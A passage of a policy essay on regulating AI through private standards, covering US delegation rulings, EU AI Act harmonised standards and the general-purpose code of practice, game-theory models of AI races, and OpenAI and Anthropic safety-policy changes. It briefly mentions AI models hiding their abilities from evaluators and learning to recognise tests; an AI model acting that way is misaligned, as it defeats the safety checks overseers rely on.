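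The courts disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit in June that the Authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The Authority and its contractor can open an investigation, demand records, search a barn, impose a fine and go to court for an injunction, all without the FTC's permission. The FTC can review a fine afterwards, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime, and the FTC has no role in the injunctions. Duncan compares this to a city where a club of car enthusiasts enforces the speed limit by stopping and ticketing drivers, and the police review the tickets later.

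The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, most recently in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control enforcement too, for example by requiring the Authority to get approval before it sues. Duncan replies that an agency cannot use regulations to change a division of powers that Congress fixed in the statute. Duncan's argument seems stronger where the statute gives a power to the private body alone, as it does with injunctions. But the Sixth Circuit has a fair point that a court should hesitate to strike down a whole system that the regulator can correct.

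The dispute is unresolved. The Fifth Circuit suspended the effect of its own ruling. On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and other states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026), and the Authority's lawyers completed their response in late August.

FINRA has stronger public supervision, which Duncan describes in detail while leaving open whether it is enough. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove its directors for cause and withdraw its recognition. The SEC can also go to court to enforce the securities laws, which FINRA cannot do. Even so, in November 2024 FINRA lost part of a case over its attempt to expel Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. Since a broker generally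 cannot do business without belonging to FINRA, this could have destroyed the firm before any public official had looked at the case. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had the chance to review the decision, but let the proceedings continue.

Some critics would go further. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that anyone who directs a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as a federal officer. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument as applied to the racing Authority, which counts as private under an earlier Supreme Court decision. Congress could avoid the question by creating a public body and having officials appoint its directors as the Constitution requires, but that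 body would be an ordinary agency.

These cases leave plenty of room for experts to draft AI rules. The legally safest statute would let a public agency change any rule for any reason, as the SEC can. It would also let the agency start, stop or take over an investigation, and would delay serious penalties until the agency had reviewed them. Some American proposals would set up a FINRA-style body for AI. The statute would need to give the agency these powers over that body from the start, because a court might not let the agency add them later. NERC's arrangement is slightly more open to challenge because FERC cannot rewrite a standard, but FERC reviews the substance of every standard before it becomes binding. The toy law is also easier to defend than the 1935 coal law, because a public commission sees each revision before it takes effect and can reject it.

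### Giving a standard weight without requiring it

A regulation can also recognise a standard without requiring firms to follow it. *Incorporation by Reference* distinguishes a regulation that requires a particular standard from one that accepts it as one way to comply, known as an accepted means of compliance. Under the second kind, firms still have a binding duty, but the duty is more general than the standard.

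The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted this approach for small aeroplanes in rules that took effect in 2017. The rules replaced many detailed design requirements with required results, such as giving the pilot a clear warning before a stall. A manufacturer shows that it has achieved these results by using a method the FAA accepts. In 2018 the FAA accepted dozens of ASTM standards for this purpose, some with its own changes. It can accept a later edition by publishing a notice, without amending the regulation, and a manufacturer with an unusual design can propose another method. The EU's presumption of conformity is based on a similar idea.

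A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it follows a recognised standard. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company whose customers sue after a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to one of several named frameworks. When a framework is revised, the company has a year to conform to the new version. The legal standard therefore updates automatically, though no company is required to follow it. But a company that knows of a danger the framework misses has less reason to deal with it, because it already has a defence.

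Courts can give a standard some legal weight even if no legislature or agency has mentioned it. American law generally requires a manufacturer to take reasonable care, and a jury may not know what that means for a metal press or a self-driving car. Marchant finds that most courts let both sides use private standards to show what reasonable care requires. Compliance helps the manufacturer's defense and noncompliance helps the injured person's claim, but neither is decisive. In one case, the court held that a jury could, but did not have to, infer that a flight of stairs was defective because it did not meet an ASTM standard. Pennsylvania is an exception because its courts do not let manufacturers use industry standards as a defense in strict liability cases, which concern the product rather than the maker's conduct.

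Following an industry standard gives only partial protection from liability because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Hardly any tugs on that coast carried working receivers, but the court still held the owner liable. Marchant adds that courts usually give more weight to standards from established bodies such as SAE or ISO than to those a group of companies writes for itself. A standard that a few AI developers wrote without outsiders might therefore protect them less than they hoped.

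A standard may have little effect until courts or regulators give it force, as self-driving cars show. UL 4600, a private standard that Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case and support it with evidence. Underwriters Laboratories revised it in March 2022, much faster than NHTSA usually revises its rules. Engineers from vehicle manufacturers helped write the main safety standards for these cars, but according to Marchant, no manufacturer had publicly committed to follow any of them as of mid-2025. Marchant proposes that courts give more protection to firms that comply, especially from punitive damages, which punish reckless conduct.

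That could work for dangers that cause many separate injuries, since insurers and lawyers can learn from each one. It protects much less against a catastrophe. A court acts after the harm, and a developer whose model helped start an epidemic could not pay for the damage. Once a possible verdict is large enough to bankrupt the firm, a larger one gives it no further reason to be careful.

### Which route could keep up with AI

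| Route | Who writes | Who approves | Who enforces | How the text changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Standards body | Agency | Agency | A new rulemaking for each edition |
| Workplace standards of 1971 | Standards bodies | OSHA, without public comment | OSHA | An ordinary rulemaking |
| Toy law | ASTM | Congress at first, then the Commission by not objecting | The Commission | Automatically after 180 days |
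| Grid reliability | NERC | FERC | NERC and FERC | NERC redrafts, sometimes on FERC's order |
| Brokers | FINRA | SEC | FINRA and SEC | FINRA proposes changes, or the SEC makes them |
| Accepted means of compliance | Usually a standards body | Agency | Agency | A notice accepting the new edition |
| Evidence in court | Standards body | Nobody | Injured people, by suing | Whenever the standards body revises it |

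The 1971 method was the quickest way to create binding rules but one of the worst ways to maintain them. Incorporation by reference involves the clearest public decision to adopt each text, but updates are slow. A court can consider a revised standard as soon as it is published, although no official has approved it and nobody has to follow it. The toy law is a reasonable compromise for a product that changes slowly and a regulator that can judge a revision in 90 days.

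None of these legal routes would let a standards committee keep pace with frontier models. Even the quick revision of UL 4600 took almost two years. Cutting the legal stage from two years to six months would still leave a test far behind the models it was meant to assess. A legislature would do better to separate the parts of the rule that can stay the same for years from the parts that will need to change sooner.

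The statute could state the duty and who must meet it, for instance that a developer may not release a model that gives meaningful help with a biological weapon. The agency would set the limit by regulation, after public comment. Tests would be accepted means of compliance, which the agency could add or withdraw by notice within weeks, and a developer with a better test could propose it. The FAA regulates small aeroplanes in a similar way. This approach would suit AI better than a deadline after which new tests become binding by default, because the agency could withdraw a test as soon as models learn to recognise it.

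Developers could reasonably object to that speed. The court in *Chrysler* insisted that a carmaker must be able to know in advance whether its product will pass, and a company that has spent months preparing a model for one test could face a different one a week before release. The agency could allow a transition period for routine changes and skip it only when a test has clearly stopped working. It would also have to let developers use other methods in practice, because if it rejected everything except its own accepted test, a court could treat the notice as a binding rule that should have gone through public comment.

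The agency would also need FERC's power to order a new standard by a fixed date and the SEC's power to write one if the private drafters fail. FERC's 90-day order quickly produced a standard on substation security because engineers already knew how to protect a substation. An equally short deadline for a standard on testing whether an AI model is hiding its abilities might produce a document without a working test, since nobody yet has a reliable way to detect this.

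## Europe's AI Act: standards written to support a law

The EU's AI Act is the fullest attempt so far to govern AI through standards. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems with a use that the Act lists, such as identifying people by their faces or ranking job applicants. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots), including frontier models. The Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems and relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

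### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product law has set essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in its reply to the Ombudsman. For high-risk AI, this process has five steps.

1. The Act states a requirement in general terms. Article 15, for example, demands an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".
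2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers the requirement.
3. Experts draft the standard, and the two bodies publish it.
4. The Commission checks the text against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
5. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to the cited standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers.

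Under the presumption, the burden of proof falls on a public authority that doubts the system's conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method must itself show that the method is good enough.

The standard has a second advantage for providers of face recognition and other biometric systems. A provider that applies harmonised standards in full may assess its own system, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A provider that does not apply them in full, or has no standard to apply, must normally bring in an outside auditor. For the other listed uses, such as hiring and education, the provider assesses its own system either way, so a missing standard does not lead to more outside scrutiny.

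If the standards bodies fail, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission can do this only if it has requested a standard and the bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, and none expected within a reasonable period. A provider that does not follow the common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard is later cited in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

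### Quality management, from the Act to the standard

The quality management system that Article 17 requires consists of written procedures for building, testing and monitoring the product. These procedures must cover thirteen subjects, including data, risk management, incident reports and the responsibilities of managers, but the Act gives little detail on any of them. For testing, providers must have procedures to apply before, during and after development, and must state how often they will carry them out. The Act does not specify which tests to run or how often.

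The Commission asked for a standard on these procedures that would include the monitoring of products already in use, and the result is EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. It was the first standard for the AI Act to be cited. The Commission plans for each cited standard to have an annex that shows companies which clauses correspond to which of the Act's requirements.

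Article 17 requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to write a test plan, assign responsibility and keep records. An inspector can check all of these, but Article 17 does not specify how accurate the ranking must be. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company must declare in its instructions for use. The standards on accuracy and robustness could define "appropriate" more precisely, but they were still in draft in October. Where no harmonised standard covers a requirement, Article 17 requires the provider to document how it will comply. The company could therefore run an excellent quality management system and still decide for itself how often the software may rank people wrongly.

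The wording of Article 40 also leaves some doubt about the protection EN 18286 gives. The article grants the presumption for the requirements on high-risk systems themselves, which are in one section of the Act, but the duty to manage quality is in the next section. In 2026 the legislature told the Commission to request standards that support a presumption for both sections, but did not change the sentence that grants the presumption. A court may have to decide whether the presumption covers quality management.

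### The missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to 21 October 2026, records two missed deadlines and one published standard. The other standards were still under development.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
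| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a faster procedure for the AI standards |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force and postpones the high-risk rules |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the first citation in the Official Journal |
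| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

Under the faster procedure of October 2025, a small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if national bodies supported it at the public enquiry. Skipping the formal vote saves months, but the national bodies then vote only once, on a text the experts may still change in response to comments. A year later the Commission proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the reform's aims as faster work and better representation of smaller companies.

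By then the legislature had changed the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement of the high-risk rules mainly to delays in producing standards and other guidance and in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied. It delays those rules by sixteen months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

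The postponement also has a permanent effect, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that a provider that lawfully sells even one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. However, a private employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never met the Act's requirements, provided that the vendor first sold it by November 2027 and has not significantly changed its design.

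The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have started the high-risk rules some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This was the better choice, because the proposal would have let a slow committee delay the law. But August 2026 was also a fixed date, and the legislature postponed it when the standards were not ready, which gives companies a precedent to cite if they want another delay.

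### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Standards for frontier models have not reached the first stage, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models. Without a request, it also cannot use Article 41 to write common specifications for these models. The Act told the Commission to request such standards where applicable. Osborne Clarke notes that the Omnibus may have replaced the whole paragraph containing that instruction or only the paragraph's opening. The instruction comes after the opening, so it may no longer be in force.

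The code of practice fills the gap. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, appointed thirteen outside experts to chair the drafting. They wrote three public drafts, took comments from nearly a thousand participants, and published the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the first meeting. Companies could argue with the chairs but could not block the code by withholding consent.

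The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's proposal for American law. A company that signs the chapter promises to:

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date;
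- assess at least four risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation;
- define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and hold back a model that exceeds them;
- protect the model against theft;
- let outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators;
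- send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release;
- report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

The chapter consists mostly of management requirements. The company sets its own risk levels, and the AI Office judges whether they are reasonable. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let American developers choose their own thresholds.

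Twenty-six companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. None of the first signatories was Chinese. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, and the Commission has warned companies in this position to expect more requests for information.

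Signing a code of practice gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Omnibus confirms that a code does not create a presumption of conformity, although a company may rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. If the AI Office challenges a signatory, the burden of proof does not shift as it would under a harmonised standard.

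The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

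Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) says the new powers make Brussels the world's top AI regulator. That is plausible on paper, but four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use them. Since August it has continued to explain what the code requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets one of the safety chapter's ten commitments. Under that commitment, a company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An inspector can check from an organisation chart whether somebody holds each responsibility,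 but nobody has a comparable test for a healthy culture.

### Are committees writing law?

A dispute over a cracked building in Dublin made the legal status of harmonised standards clearer. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre there with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued, and the stone's quality had to be judged partly against a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

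In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that the harmonised standard formed part of EU law, because the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference, and publication had legal effects. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was good enough under a sales contract. A company that satisfies a regulator by following an AI standard may therefore still lose a contract dispute with a customer.

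Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if these standards are law, they should be drafted as openly as other laws. In its reply, the European Commission accepts that it must monitor the work closely and check each final draft. Since the ruling, it has written new guidance for its reviewers and moved the citations from the notices series of the Official Journal to the legislation series. Once a standard is cited, the Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content, as long as the drafters follow the procedures and the text fits the law. Some choices about content are political as well as technical, so this leaves a gap in oversight.

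For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones, regardless of sex. It accepts 45 men, of whom 40 are qualified, and 24 women, of whom 16 are qualified. The error rates are equal, yet 89 per cent of the accepted men are qualified and only 67 per cent of the accepted women. An employer who notices may start to distrust the women's results. The vendor could make acceptance equally reliable for both sexes, but then the error rates would differ, and the tool might reject more of the qualified women. Engineers can measure either kind of fairness, but choosing one for a standard means deciding who should bear the tool's mistakes.

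The system has real safeguards: the standards are voluntary, elected legislators wrote the requirements behind them, courts can review the result, and Article 41 allows the Commission to take over if a standard neglects fundamental rights. But their effect is limited. Most companies will prefer the presumption of conformity to an argument with a regulator, so a voluntary measure of fairness may become the usual one. The Act also directs the committees' participants to promote investment, innovation and competitiveness, political aims that can conflict with strict protection. It would be better if the legislature or the Commission chose the kind of fairness and the tolerable difference, and left the committee to write the test.

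In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice overruled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profits copies of four harmonised standards, because people have to be able to learn what the law requires of them. Three of the standards were on toys and one was on the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission had refused partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. Public.Resource.Org also won the 2023 American case on posting incorporated standards online, where the judges treated its non-commercial posting as fair use, an exception to copyright. The European judges relied instead on the law on access to official documents and did not decide whether standards can have copyright at all.

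A non-profit in America may publish a standard that has become law, while in Europe the Commission must disclose one on request. Neither ruling requires a standards body to give its text away. Sales help pay for drafting, so if free access reduces them, governments may have to pay more of the cost, as the Commission already does through grants for the AI standards.

### Why the standards are late

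The Commission's timetable caused part of the delay. It allowed 23 months for work that often takes a standards body about three years. The Act did not become final until well over a year after the request, so the experts had to draft clauses for a law whose wording could still change. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal 41 months after the request, but only 27 months after the Act's publication. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's own scientists, still projected that the high-risk rules would apply after two or three years.

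The procedures are slow, but a comparison with cybersecurity suggests that they are not the main cause of the delay. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The European Commission requested standards for it in February 2025, and its *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first came out on 18 November, about 21 months later. The work went through the same European system, but security engineers had decades of earlier standards to build on, and the law was already final when they started.

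Industry resistance is harder to assess. The dispute over whether to base the quality management standard on ISO/IEC 42001 caused a delay of more than a year, and large technology companies were on one side. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Their request shows that many firms wanted a delay, but outsiders cannot check whether the firms' employees caused one in the committees, because the minutes are confidential.

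The order in which the standards appear is better evidence. The quality management standard was the first to reach the Official Journal, even though it was the subject of the best-documented fight with industry. Its drafters could draw on long experience of auditing companies' procedures. Standards on accuracy, robustness and data quality need measures that work for both medical devices and hiring tools, and researchers have not agreed on many of these measures. Immature science therefore seems to explain more of the remaining delay than obstruction does, though the timetable was much of the reason for the early missed deadlines.

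The code of practice took only nine months to write, partly because its chairs could overrule objections and partly because they let companies set their own levels of acceptable risk. If the Commission wrote common specifications, it could also overrule objections, but its officials would have no better scientific basis than the committee for deciding how accurate a hiring tool has to be.

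## Why a firm may not pay for safety alone

The European code of practice lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that accepts less risk has to do more testing and faces longer delays, and premise 4 of the argument for binding standards is that it also loses business to less careful rivals. Whether this happens depends on how much the safeguards cost, how much business a careless rival can take, and how badly carelessness hurts the firms themselves.

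### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two firms each earn 10 units of money from their AI models. Thorough testing costs a firm 2. If only one firm skips the tests, it releases its model sooner and takes 4 from its rival. But skipping the tests makes accidents more likely, and after an accident at either firm, both lose customers and public trust. Each firm that skips the tests therefore causes an expected loss of L for itself and another L for its rival.

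- If both test, each ends up with 10 − 2 = 8.
- If both skip, each bears the loss twice and ends up with 10 − 2L.
- If one skips, it gets 10 + 4 − L = 14 − L, and the firm that tested gets 10 − 2 − 4 − L = 4 − L.

If its rival tests, a firm gains by skipping when 14 − L is more than 8, or when L is below 6. If its rival skips, the firm gains by skipping when 10 − 2L is more than 4 − L, which is also when L is below 6. So when L is below 6, each firm skips, whatever it expects the other to do. Yet when L is above 1, both would be better off if both tested, because 8 is then more than 10 − 2L.

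| | L = 0.5 | L = 3 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 8 each | 8 each | 8 each |
| Both skip | 9 each | 4 each | −4 each |
| The firm that skips alone | 13.5 | 11 | 7 |
| The firm that tests alone | 3.5 | 1 | −3 |
| What happens without a rule | Both skip | Both skip | Both test |
| What a binding rule does for each firm | Costs it 1 | Gains it 4 | Nothing |

If L is below 1, the firms prefer no rule. If L is between 1 and 6, they are in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Cihon described, in which each firm skips testing if left alone but both gain from a rule that makes them test. If L is above 6, each firm tests without a rule because it would lose more from an accident than it could win from its rival. Premise 4 is therefore true only when L is between 1 and 6.

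A rule changes a firm's decision only if the expected penalty for breaking it is large enough. Skipping testing gains the firm 6 (the 2 it saves plus a swing of 4 in business) but costs it L, so testing is the better choice if the expected penalty exceeds 6 − L. If L is 3, the expected penalty must exceed 3. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine must then exceed 12, which is more than the firm earns. If the 10 in the example is turnover, the EU's usual maximum fine of 3 per cent is only 0.3, and even with certain detection, it would make testing the better choice only if L were above 5.7. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is a much stronger deterrent.

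L includes only the two firms' losses. Suppose each firm that skips also causes an expected loss of 20 to outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital that a cyberattack shuts down. With L at 0.5, both firms skip and earn 18 between them, while outsiders lose 40. The firms would have a sound commercial reason to oppose a rule that the public badly needs. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would also be outsiders. The case for compulsion can therefore be strong even if Premise 4 is false, but it then rests on protecting the public, with no assurance that the firms will get anything in return.

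Real firms also have to estimate L, and their estimates may differ. A firm that puts L at 7 will test even if its rival doesn't, and will lose business to a rival that puts L at 2 and skips testing. The rival expects to earn 12 by skipping while the other firm tests, compared with 8 under a rule that makes both test. It would resist the rule even though, at an L of 2, both firms do better when both test than when both skip.

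### Models of an AI race

The firms in this example can only test or skip, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) can choose any level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

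If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs the same two effects. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth its safety level times e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen one time in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when

safety level = μ / (e × n),

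or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and the enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

Neither team gains from the risk, because both have cut safety by the same amount and each still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe. A rule requiring complete safety would double each team's expected payoff, from a quarter to a half. This is a clear example of premise 4, since the rule removes the danger without changing either team's chance of winning.

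Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds once the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at two thirds if they also learn each other's. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none if the second team is close behind. A law that made AI developers publish what their models can do might therefore make the race more dangerous unless it also set a minimum level of safety.

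That model has one finish line and one winner. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also lets firms earn along the way. They work through many rounds of development, earn something in each, and compete for a large final prize. A safe firm pays a cost each round. An unsafe firm avoids that cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Regulation is modelled as a chance that an unsafe firm is caught and earns nothing that round. Firms tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well rather than calculate their best move, and the model tracks which strategy spreads.

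When the prize is near, its size outweighs everything else. Two safe firms share it. Two unsafe firms reach it s times as fast, but each has a probability p of a setback that makes it lose its share. Safety is therefore better for both when s × (1 − p) is below 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe firm racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback. This tempts firms to skip precautions, so safe behaviour spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for p are about 33 and 78 per cent.

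These thresholds produce the same three cases as the two-firm example. When the risk is high, firms choose to be safe without a rule. When the risk is in the middle, they are in a "dilemma zone", where they would all do better being safe but drift into carelessness. When the risk is low, speed is worth the danger, and a rule that slows everyone down makes firms worse off. The dilemma zone widens as the speed advantage of carelessness shrinks. If carelessness makes a firm only 5 per cent faster, the zone covers risks from about 5 to 68 per cent.

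When the prize is distant, the problem is reversed. Firms depend on what they earn each round, so most of them play safe, and they can be more cautious than is good for them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up, concludes that under some conditions in this long race a regulator should encourage risk-taking. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) makes the length of the race uncertain by giving each round a fixed chance of being followed by another. It still finds a dilemma zone where regulation is needed.

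The warnings about excessive regulation need a large qualification, because welfare in the 2019 model is only the average payoff of the competitors. Han and colleagues got the same results when a setback also hurt the other racers, but counting harm to people outside the race would shrink the range in which speed is worth the risk. The models are better guides to how incentives work than to which zone the AI industry is in, because nobody has measured p.

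*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares two ways to punish carelessness. Punishing every unsafe firm reduces carelessness in the dilemma zone but also suppresses useful risk-taking elsewhere. Punishing only firms that break a voluntary safety commitment achieves much of the same reduction without suppressing useful risk-taking. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar by requiring a developer to follow the framework it wrote. But this works only if the firm can't rewrite its commitment just before keeping it becomes expensive.

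### Safeguards that depend on rivals

One strategy in the 2019 model is to play safe in the first round and then copy the rival's last move. In a long race with weak monitoring, this strategy resists unsafe competitors better than always playing safe does. In a short race it doesn't help, because an unsafe firm's head start from the first round is enough to win the prize. Leading AI developers have written milder versions of this strategy into their safety policies.

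OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model that reaches "High", for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. However, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

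The last condition matters most because it requires a firm to stay more careful than the rival it is responding to. Without that requirement, two firms could keep citing each other's lapses until neither had any safeguards left. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

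OpenAI's clause is from April 2025 and may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The new monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing power, a substantial expense for a company if its competitors do not bear it too. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

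### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its rivals. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy and dropped this commitment.

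The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful firms would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument goes further than premise 4 because it implies that pausing alone could make the world less safe as well as the company poorer. Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

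In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its models had come so close to some danger thresholds that nobody could tell whether they had crossed them, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the evidence was too weak to show that it was high. The US government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible".

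The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it found it could afford alone. An appendix then lists three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
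- If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commits to a delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless. The equivalent in the two-firm example is a firm that promises to test if it has the market to itself or if its rival also tests, but promises nothing if its rival skips testing. Premise 4 predicts that a promise would be hardest to keep in that last case.

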